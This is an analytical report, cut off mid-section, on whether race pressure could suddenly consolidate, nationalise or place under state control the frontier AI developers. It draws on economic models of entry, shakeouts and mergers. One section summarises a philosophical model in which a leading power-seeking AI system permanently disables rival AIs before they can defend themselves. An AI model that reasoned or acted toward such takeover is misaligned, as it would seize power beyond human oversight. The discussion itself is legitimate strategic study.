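# Consolidation, nationalisation and state control of AI developers under arms-race pressure

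## The question and the present set of AI developers

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Only a handful exist, nearly all in the United States and China. They compete for customers, researchers and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models), and their governments compete too. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster because a rival's gain is one's own loss. It can act on companies, states or both.

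That pressure might change the structure of the industry as well as speed it up. A developer that cannot afford to keep up may close, sell itself or merge with a rival. Any of these is consolidation, which leaves fewer independent frontier developers. A government that fears losing to another government may take ownership of a company or its main assets, which is nationalisation. It may instead leave ownership unchanged and dictate what the company builds, releases or sells. This is state control without ownership, which Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke call soft nationalisation. The extreme case is a centralised project, a single state-directed effort that absorbs or replaces a country's separate developers.

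The question is whether race pressure causes sudden changes in how many frontier developers exist, who owns them and who directs them. The disagreement is about whether the changes would be sudden. Few people would be surprised if governments and AI companies grew closer over twenty years, and laws, rivals and safety practices could adjust during that time. They would have much less time to adjust if the change happened within months.

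### Number, ownership and control

The number of frontier AI developers, their ownership and their control can change independently. In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with his AI company xAI, a deal mentioned in Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*. This gave xAI a new owner but left the number of frontier developers the same, because SpaceX had not been one. A merger between two frontier developers would reduce the number, even without government involvement. A government that orders a company to hold back a model changes control of the company, but not its ownership or the number of developers.

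The size of a shareholding can be misleading, because some small holdings, called golden shares, carry a veto or other special rights. A one percent stake with a veto may matter more than a passive thirty percent stake.

Control has four parts. Custody is possession of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run, copy or alter the model. Access is permission to use or examine the model without possessing it. Release authority is the power to decide whether and to whom a model is made available. Research direction is the choice of which models to train, for what purpose, and what not to pursue.

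A public testing body that examines a model before launch has access to it. If it can also veto the launch, it has release authority, even without a copy of the weights. A defence ministry that buys most of a company's output can influence its research direction without any formal power. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download gives up custody, access and release authority over that model all at once, and no government can restore them.

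Different fears probably push governments towards different powers. A government that worries about theft by a foreign rival has reason to want custody of what might be stolen, or at least guards around it. For one that worries about misuse, authority over releases would be enough. A government convinced that it is losing the race will care most about directing research, which is the hardest of the four powers to exercise from outside a company.

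### Where the question comes from

Allan Dafoe posed this question to researchers in *AI Governance* (2018), when companies still published most of their basic AI research. In the section "Control, Closing, and Securitization", Dafoe suggested that this openness could end if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as strategically important for armies or economies. Securitisation here means a state starting to treat AI research as a matter of national security. Dafoe asked how likely securitisation was before AI reached transformative capabilities, which legal and other tools a state could use to control AI companies, and how the companies would respond to their own government's involvement.

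Dafoe also asked whether leading groups or states could form alliances to keep their lead, and what difference it makes if the leading team is a state or has a state close behind it. Dafoe noted that AI rewards scale, which may leave a few firms with most of the value, and asked whether countries would back consortia of domestic or allied companies to compete in such a market. The agenda also gives a reason why some might welcome a smaller field. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. Dafoe left open whether close races are more dangerous, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

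Two months before that version of the agenda, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted outright in *AI Nationalism* that progress in machine learning would set off an arms race between countries and that governments would protect their national champions. These are private companies that a government favours to help them beat foreign rivals. Hogarth listed nine things a state can do: fund research, set standards, subsidise venture capital, invest directly in key companies, become their main customer, block foreign takeovers, block foreign investment, block foreign partnerships, or nationalise companies. He ordered them by how often governments had taken each step over the previous decade, which does not imply that states must take them in sequence. He expected much more activity near the bottom of the list within a few years.

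The essay's main case is DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth thought Britain would have been better off with an independent DeepMind, and wondered whether the government should have blocked the sale or could even reverse it. Hogarth also argued that states are slow to start but then move very fast, citing the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which by Hogarth's figures grew from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. This is a single case from a world war, and the American government was building a new industry rather than taking over companies already at the front of a field.

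Hogarth's record since 2018 is mixed. He predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it would care more about strength against China. It sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023. His essay also named Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as dominant. It described OpenAI as a non-profit that might help make AI a global public good, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Much of the change at the frontier since then has come from new entrants, which a theory of consolidation has to allow for.

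In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) considered the number of actors out of concern about conflict between powerful AI systems or the people using them. Clifton doubted that one dominant actor is clearly safer than several, even though it would have no rival left to fight once it became dominant, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are most peaceful. Clifton raised three questions in the section on strategy and governance. Would rapid jumps in AI capability make a single dominant actor more likely? Which distribution of power carries the least risk of catastrophic failures of cooperation? And if there were good reason to want more or less concentration, which policies would achieve it without feeding an arms race?

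Clifton names states and AI labs as the key actors but does not ask who owns or directs the labs. Clifton also asks how a jump in the technology would affect the number of actors. This report is about the effects of race pressure, which could reduce the number of actors or increase state involvement even if the technology improves at a steady rate.

### The developers in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, became the first frontier developer to sell shares to the public. Its seven founders together hold about 10 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives lower values than that headline for the close of the first day: about $1.3 trillion counting the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes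 shares that people have a right to receive later.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, in the last completed funding round reported by *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). It has since sought money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In October, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described a plan to raise up to $30 billion from the investment firm Coatue and investors in the United Arab Emirates. By 1 December the target had fallen to $20 billion and the round was still open, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

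Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no market price of its own. *What SpaceX Actually Owns, Ranked* (finanzen.at, 2026) estimates that SpaceX is worth about $1.8 trillion, but that figure includes rockets and much else besides the former xAI.

| Developer | Owner | Rough value | Government tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public shareholders; founders hold about 10% | $1.4 trillion on 1 December | Defense Department agreement (2025) |
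| OpenAI | Private investors and a non-profit foundation | $852 billion in March; now seeking $1.25 trillion | Defense Department agreement (2025); Emirati investors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | No separate price | Defense Department agreement (2025) |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Public shareholders, with Musk in charge | $1.8 trillion for the whole company | Defense Department agreement (2025); rocket launches for the government |

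The agreements in the last column date from the summer of 2025, when the US Defense Department signed one with each of the four developers, worth up to $200 million apiece. These sums are tiny compared with the developers' valuations, and a purchase agreement gives the buyer little more than access. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a larger tie, in which the government would "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres. She then walked the remark back, as Eadicicco and Duffy recount. A government that guarantees a company's debts usually gets some say in how the company runs.

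In China the developers at or near the frontier include Alibaba, a publicly traded shopping and cloud company that makes the Qwen models; DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; and Moonshot, a start-up partly backed by Alibaba. Alibaba's market value, like Alphabet's, mostly reflects other businesses. The developers' main tie to the government is through regulation. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to register chatbots with the state's internet regulator before offering them to the public, so the state already has part of the authority over releases. Hogarth reported talk in 2018 of the government taking 1 percent "special management shares", a form of golden share, in technology companies.

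Whether SpaceX still belongs on the list is debatable. *SpaceX-Aktie*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net, cites a New York Times report that Musk told staff the company was behind in AI and could earn more by renting its compute to competitors. In August Musk temporarily renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for compute and Alphabet pays about $800 million, and either side can end these contracts on 90 days' notice. A company can apparently gradually stop being a frontier developer without closing, merging or announcing anything. Meta is another borderline case.

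The competitors also have financial and commercial ties to one another. The Korea Times reported that Google and Microsoft both bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and that Google is among the partners to which Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion for computing. Google is therefore Anthropic's rival, shareholder and supplier. The two companies can reasonably be called independent because neither runs the other, but they are not fully independent.

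### Counting developers

A plain headcount treats a giant and a straggler alike. Economists who study concentration more often use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first company's share as a fraction of the whole, and so on. H is the chance that two dollars of the industry's revenue, picked at random, both went to the same company. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of developers. Five companies of equal size give H = 0.2 and an effective number of 5. If one of the five has nearly all the revenue, the effective number falls close to 1.

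Take an invented industry of four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so there are 3.3 effective developers. Losing one of the four can then mean quite different things:

| Event | Shares afterwards (%) | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| The two smallest merge | 40, 30, 30 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
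| The smallest closes and the rest divide its share in proportion | 44, 33, 22 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| The two largest merge | 70, 20, 10 | 0.54 | 1.9 |

The number of companies falls from four to three in every case. A merger raises the index H by twice the product of the two companies' shares (2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the two smallest), so mergers between large companies raise it much more than mergers between small ones.

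The harder problem is choosing what to take shares of. Revenue is the usual choice, though a developer can have the best model and few customers. Compute is closer to what decides a race, but using it means deciding whether the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX count towards Anthropic's share or SpaceX's, and that choice could change the index a good deal. The index also depends on whether it covers one country or the world. If the United States and China each ran one centralised project of equal size, the effective number would be 1 within each country and 2 in the world. Even a count of one need not end all rivalry. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* raises the possibility that teams inside a single project may still race each other.

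### What would count as a sudden change

Here, a discontinuity is a change in the number, ownership or government control of developers that is large compared with the trend before it. Any threshold is partly arbitrary. If the effective number of developers had been falling by 0.1 or 0.2 a year, a fall of 1 or more within twelve months would count. In the invented industry, a merger of the two largest companies would count because it lowers the effective number by about 1.5, but a merger of the two smallest would not.

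The natural measure of state ownership is the state's stake in each developer, weighted by the developer's size. Fully nationalising a company with 40 percent of the industry would raise this measure from 0 to 40 percent in a day. A 10 percent government stake in the same company would add only 4 points, and a few such stakes spread over several years would look like a trend.

Control is better recorded in a grid than as a single percentage. The grid lists developers down one side and custody, access, release authority and research direction along the other, and shows which of these powers a government holds over each developer. A discontinuity would be a government gaining, within about a year, a power it had lacked over the developers that make up most of the frontier. The record should include both the date a government acquires a legal power and the date it first uses it, because such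 powers can go unused for decades. The government-led project that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 would show up in the grid, and probably also in the other two measures.

The number of AI developers could fall sharply for reasons other than race pressure. Exame reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of roughly $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter, against Anthropic's $567 million. If a developer with losses on that scale ran out of willing investors and sold itself, race pressure would be a cause only to the extent that fear of rivals had driven its spending. A race between states is easier to defend as the cause when a government acts soon after a foreign advance and gives that advance as its reason, though governments sometimes cite a foreign rival to justify things they already wanted to do.

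## How the cost of competing changes the number of developers

A developer pays for research and training before it sells anything, and these costs are fixed, meaning they are the same whether the model attracts a thousand users or a billion. The number of developers that can survive depends largely on how high these costs are compared with the sales that developers are competing for.

### A market with room for four

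Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on AI models, and n equally good developers compete for that money, each with a fixed cost of F. In a standard textbook version of this market, each developer gets 1/n of the sales. It keeps 1/n of that revenue after paying the running costs of serving its customers, because more rivals mean lower prices. Each therefore earns S/n² towards its fixed cost, and new developers enter until that sum only just covers F:

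S/n² = F, so n = √(S/F)

If S is 400 and F is 25, four developers break even. A fifth would cut each developer's earnings to 16, so all five would lose money. If F rises to 100, only two can stay.

| Total sales S | Fixed cost F | Developers n |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 4 |
| 400 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 8 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 4 |

When sales quadruple and the fixed cost stays at 25, the number of developers only doubles. If the fixed cost quadruples too, the number stays at four, so an industry can become much larger this way without making room for new developers.

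Smoothly rising costs still force developers out one at a time. With S held at 400, the fourth developer has to leave once F passes 25, the third once it passes 44, and the second once it passes 100. If F quadrupled every year, all three would leave within about twelve months.

The formula assumes that prices stay above the running cost. If identical models competed on price alone, prices would fall to the running cost, no developer would recover F, and the market could support only one developer. OpenAI has already cut prices on its lower-cost models and told investors that it might cut them further, according to The Paypers.

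### When developers choose the cost themselves

So far F has been a given, like the price of building a salt works. AI developers, however, choose how much to spend on a model, and each takes its rivals into account when choosing.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. A bigger market could hold many more firms when their products were much alike, as with salt and sugar. In industries where firms could win customers by advertising, such as breakfast cereals and soft drinks, the leaders spent more on advertising as the market grew, and a few firms stayed dominant however large it became.

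The algebra is short. Suppose that making a model 1 percent better costs β percent more. Each developer raises its spending until an extra dollar earns back only a dollar. In the simplest version of Sutton's model, which otherwise matches the market above, this happens when

F = 2S(n − 1)² / (βn³)

Substituting that into the entry condition gives

(n − 1)² / n = β/2

The number of developers no longer depends on the size of the market, S. When β is 4.5, the market has room for four developers, which spend 25 each if S is 400 and 250 each if S is 4,000. When β is 1, it has room for only two. A lower β makes it easier to improve a model by spending more, so each developer has more reason to outspend the others and the market holds fewer of them.

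Sutton extended the argument to research spending in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) and found an exception. Makers of flow meters, which measure liquid or gas moving through a pipe, use several technologies suited to different jobs. A firm that spends heavily on one type takes few customers from the others, so many firms survive. AI developers sell general-purpose models, and a better one can win customers in programming, law and customer service at once. That looks more like the breakfast cereal case. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic, expects that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". Singlehurst has an obvious interest in that being true. If most customers turn out to want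 a cheap model that is good enough, a developer will gain much less by outspending its rivals.

### Shakeouts

Sutton's theory concerns where an industry ends up, while the economist Steven Klepper studied how it gets there. Economists call a collapse in the number of firms in an industry a shakeout. The United States had about 270 carmakers in 1909 and fewer than ten in 1941, although annual car sales had grown from roughly 124,000 in 1909 to more than 4 million in 1929. The number of American tyre makers peaked at about 275 in 1922 and roughly halved by the end of the decade.

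In *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996), Klepper traced shakeouts to research that lowers production costs. A method that saves $1 per tyre is worth $1 million a year to a firm making a million tyres, but only $10,000 to a firm making ten thousand. If finding the method costs $100,000, only the large firm will look for it. As the large firm's costs fall, so do prices, and the small firm can no longer cover its own costs. Firms that entered early tend to survive because they have had longer to grow. Eventually prices are too low to attract new entrants, and the number of firms can only fall.

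In AI too, and on a larger scale, a cost-saving method is worth more to a developer that spends more. Anthropic's computing bill for the first six months of 2026 was almost $9 billion, according to figures from Khaleej Times, so a method that cut its computing needs by a tenth would have saved it close to $900 million. The same method would have saved a start-up with a hundredth of that bill about $9 million.

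Klepper's theory predicts that AI will lose its small and late entrants first. It also suggests that this will happen more slowly than the word "shakeout" implies. Even the tyre industry, which lost firms unusually fast, took several years to lose half of them.

### Giving up or pushing harder

Firms in Klepper's model respond to prices but not to a particular rival's lead. Models of patent races add that response. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, describes two firms that pay for successive steps towards a single prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each step costs 30. A leader two steps from the end has 60 left to pay. A rival four steps away would have to pay 120, more than the prize is worth, so it stops. A rival three steps away would have to pay 90, which is worthwhile only if it expects to win. It knows the leader can finish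 first, so it may well stop too. Once the rival has stopped, the leader can finish at whatever pace suits it.

Johannes Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004) finds instead that, in a race with no end, effort can be greatest when the firms are far apart. In his model, the firm in front earns more while it stays there, and luck partly decides who advances. A leader already well ahead may spend heavily because a little more distance could convince its rival to give up. The rival may spend heavily to avoid being pushed that far back.

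For AI, the Harris and Vickers model predicts that developers that fall well behind will quit early, and that competition will then ease among those left. In Hörner's model, developers can keep spending intensely even when one is far ahead, possibly for years. Which model fits better depends on whether developers believe the race has a finish line. Selling chatbots and coding tools has no finish line, but a company might expect the race to be won by whoever first builds an AI that can improve itself. That company has reason to quit if it is sure it will come second.

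### What developers spend and what they have raised

Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. If fixed costs had stayed the same, the fifteenfold rise over the first two years would have allowed almost four times as many developers under the entry condition (√15 ≈ 3.9). The number of developers did not grow nearly that much, so either fixed costs also rose a great deal or the simple formula leaves something out.

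Anthropic's accounts show both its revenue and its costs rising. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 percent on a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its computing bill rose less than fourfold, so competing became cheaper relative to sales. In the third quarter, revenue rose another 47 percent, to almost $17 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter turned into a loss. Anthropic has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing partners. Spread over ten years, that would be nearly $90 billion a year, more than the $81 billion annual rate at which it was earning revenue at the end of October.

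Some of this computing serves customers, a running cost that a small developer could avoid by having fewer of them. The training runs cost surprisingly little by comparison. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from the company's chief scientist. On Nvidia's H100 chip, at $2 an hour and 40 percent of peak speed, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $140 million. The other expenses are researchers, experiments, failed attempts, and chips reserved years ahead. Developers choose how much to spend on those, which supports Sutton's account over one in which the technology alone makes entry expensive.

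The entry condition also assumes that sales cover all of a developer's costs, but for now investors cover a good part of them. Anthropic (2026) reported final proceeds of $93.5 billion from its November share offering, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. A private sale alongside it raised another $26 billion from seven companies, including the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Several of these companies supply AI developers with the equipment that the money will be spent on.

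SpaceX's public offering in June raised a final total of $85.7 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Final IPO Tally Shifts Upward to $85.7 Billion* (2026). The stated uses included computing for AI, rockets and satellites (Space Daily, *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut*, 2026). In the same week, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, to help the former xAI compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

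Funding of this kind keeps a developer going while its sales fall short, but it can stop suddenly. The Paypers reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in October and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of December. But if it kept losing money at the rate of its latest quarterly operating loss, about $13.5 billion, the $20 billion it was seeking on 1 December would last less than five months. A developer in that position could look financially healthy until a funding round failed.

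SpaceX, by contrast, already seemed keener to rent out its compute than to compete two months after raising all that money. Harris and Vickers would expect a well-funded laggard to ease off, while Hörner's model makes this less likely, but one company's behaviour over one summer is weak evidence. If SpaceX did withdraw, it also strengthened a leader, because Anthropic now rents the chips.

### Who left and who arrived

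Several start-ups that were training large models in 2023 have stopped trying to match the leaders. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI stopped in 2024, when larger companies hired their leading staff and paid to license their technology. Germany's Aleph Alpha turned to helping businesses and governments use AI. In China, 01.AI stopped training its largest models and began building products on other companies' models. These were mostly small firms that had entered late, the kind that Klepper's theory predicts will drop out.

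Meta is harder to classify because it has far more money than any of those start-ups but is now one of Anthropic's largest customers. Khaleej Times reports that Meta wants to rely less on Anthropic as it builds up its own models.

The new entrants fit Klepper's model less well. Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI all started in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the potential rewards obvious. Alibaba is an older company, but it released its first Qwen models that year. China is partly a separate market because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so Chinese developers had customers at home who were not already using the leading American companies' models. Alibaba can also recover the cost of a model by selling cloud computing, and a hedge fund's profits financed DeepSeek's growth. Neither has to cover F by selling models, so the entry condition does not constrain them in the usual way.

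New entrants can also start from other people's work. All three Chinese developers have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI had previewed the first such model only four months before R1, without publishing the method.

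Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, is a cheaper kind of copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so it helps followers stay close to the leader but is a poor way to overtake it.

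The gap between the leading AI models and those behind them depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates predate most of the acceleration that developers have reported this year.

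Open-weight models lower the fixed cost for newcomers, who can skip much of the early research, but they also lower the prices that every developer can charge. Khaleej Times cites a Capgemini survey in which 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. Developers that depend on selling a second-best closed model seem the most exposed, because customers who want the best model will buy from the leader and those who want to save money can download an open one. Open weights could therefore keep the technology widely available while reducing the number of companies that can afford to work at the frontier.

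### AI that speeds up AI research

All of this assumes that followers can learn faster than leaders can make new discoveries. That may stop being true if the leader's own models do much of its research, because better models would speed up the research that improves the next model.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the details. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no significant bottleneck that would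 stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative and explained that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation is some evidence that competitors do not have the material yet and could catch up if it got out.

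OpenAI's figures concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the record back to GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99 on a test made from OpenAI's own code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

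These numbers can be used to estimate how far a follower is behind the leader. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft ran its new model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's test with OpenAI's permission, and it scored 0.819. The OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, improving by that difference of 0.06 would have taken more than two and a half years. At its pace since February, it would take about four and a half months. When a leader speeds up, a given gap in quality represents less time, so a follower that stays a fixed number of months behind falls further behind in quality.

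However, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of benchmark results. Microsoft could therefore be near OpenAI on loss and well behind on benchmarks.

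The acceleration may also have a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI attributes most of the drop in loss to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute. If so, the gain came from catching up and would not recur.

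The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes a similar case about Anthropic from public benchmark results. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have had the same speedup later. On this account, the acceleration that METR found came from a follower catching up by adopting an existing method. METR had internal evidence pointing to AI assistance that nostalgebraist did not have. But OpenAI had both the lead and the faster growth in 2024 and Anthropic still caught up, which is hard to reconcile with a leader pulling steadily further ahead.

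Benchmark results may also overstate how much AI helps in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. In that data, the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. But Naam used little data from Anthropic, where METR found the strongest effect.

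Whether a leader could pull away from its followers depends on who benefits from the speed-up. Suppose a follower is six months behind and only the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower one, so the gap has grown from six months' worth to eighteen. If both double their pace, the follower is still six months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress. Followers can buy or download much of what leaders release, but they cannot use the stronger models that leaders keep for internal work, so a developer that stops releasing its best models would have a better chance of pulling away. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and if one developer made them first, a six-month delay could leave the others far behind.

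### "The Polarity Problem"

A research lead is not a permanent monopoly, because a rival that is far behind can keep working. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first very powerful AI system could make its lead permanent by disabling the others. The competitors they consider are power-seeking AI systems acting for themselves, rather than companies, and they define an attack as anything that permanently disables a rival that has no defence.

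The basic model compares three lengths of time. LT is how far the second system lags behind the first, AT is how long an attack takes to prepare and carry out, and DT is how long a defence takes. The first system ends up alone if

AT < LT + DT

The attacker has an advantage because the defender must make up its lag as well as build its defence. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the second system's defence is ready after 63 days, too late to stop the attack. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, a 3-day defence is ready after 18 days, before the attack is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the probability of a single survivor at about 0.3 percent in this second case, allowing each figure to vary by a few days. In their other worked example, for someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days, the probability is at least 92 percent.

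The condition does not include the time a system needs to become powerful, because the basic model assumes this time is the same for both systems, so it cancels out. METR's findings are a reason to doubt that assumption. If the leader's own AI shortened this period to six months while the second system still needed twelve, the difference would act as six extra months of lag, and an attack that was previously too slow might succeed.

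Attacking also has to be worth the risk. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the systems weigh possible gains and losses, a leader usually attacked unless failure carried a heavy penalty. Uncertainty about who was ahead made attacks less attractive, since a system that wrongly believes it is leading may be attacked before its defence is finished. Having more rivals also made attacks less attractive, because an attacker has to defeat all of them to end up alone.

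The model rules out bargaining, which probably makes it too pessimistic about coexistence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a leader could accept any concessions and still attack later. They also expect the leader's head start over second place to be shorter when more groups are building such systems, because more of them will be close behind. Each developer that closes or merges before these systems are built could therefore lengthen that head start.

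## Mergers between developers, private and government-arranged

In the simplest economic models, companies that merge with a rival to escape a costly race usually lose money by doing so, because the rivals that stay out collect most of the benefit.

### Why merging can lose money

*Losses from Horizontal Merger* (Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds, 1983) shows that companies can earn less after merging than they did separately. It models a market of identical companies that each choose how much to produce, where the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. Suppose there are five companies and each earns 100. When two of them merge, they stop taking sales from each other, so they produce less than before and the price rises. The other three then expand, which pushes the price part of the way back down. Once everyone has adjusted, each of the four remaining companies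 earns 144. The merged pair used to earn 200 between them, so the merger costs them 56, while each of the other three companies gains 44.

A race for a prize works in a similar way. Suppose n equal developers compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of what they all spend. Each spends until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens at (n − 1)V/n². It wins with probability 1/n, so on average it nets

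V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n²

With five developers, each nets 0.04V. Two that merge become one of four and net 0.0625V, less than the 0.08V they made apart.

| Rivals that merge, out of five | Market: apart | Market: merged | Race: apart | Race: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 144 | 0.08V | 0.0625V |
| 3 | 300 | 225 | 0.12V | 0.111V |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0.16V | 0.25V |
| 5 | 500 | 900 | 0.20V | V |

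A merger of three firms loses money in both models. A merger of four only breaks even in the market model but makes a good profit in the race model. Mergers are therefore likely to be either rare or very large.

A very large merger is hard to arrange, however. If four of five developers merge, they share 0.25V, or 0.0625V each, while the fifth gets 0.25V to itself, so each developer would prefer to be the one left out. Such an industry could keep the same number of developers for years and then lose three of them in one deal, perhaps because a government made the holdouts join.

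Real mergers can still be profitable if they save enough money. The two developers in the race lose 0.0175V by merging, so they come out ahead if the merger saves them more than 1.75 percent of the prize. The saving might be much larger. In the market with sales of 400 and a fixed cost of 25, four developers only break even. If two of them merge and need just one research programme, each of the three remaining companies earns 44 and keeps 19 after its fixed cost. That profit would attract a new fourth developer, so the gain lasts only as long as newcomers stay out.

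Rivals are also rarely equal. Suppose one of the five developers in the race pays 20 percent more than the others for the same progress. It nets about 0.006V, and each of the others nets about 0.053V. A stronger developer that buys it and drops its costly methods nets 0.0625V, slightly more than the 0.059V the two earned separately. Leaders are therefore more likely to buy stragglers than equals are to merge. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mention research in which the leader of an endless technology race tends to become a monopolist. If AI is such a race, a developer that is falling behind should sell early, while a rival still thinks it worth buying.

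In both models, a merged company is no stronger than either of the companies that formed it, which is unrealistic if both owned data centres. Martin Perry and Robert Porter showed in *Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger* (1985) that more mergers are profitable when the new company keeps the capital of both. For AI developers that capital is mostly chips, and two developers short of compute might together train a model that neither could train alone. They could also stay separate and rent the compute, as Anthropic does from SpaceX.

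The market result also depends on companies choosing quantities. Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson found in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (1985) that when companies sell somewhat different products and compete on price, outsiders respond to a merger by raising their own prices, and mergers of any size are profitable. AI developers do set prices, but a shortage of chips can limit how many customers they serve, so each model is probably partly right.

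### Deals with stragglers

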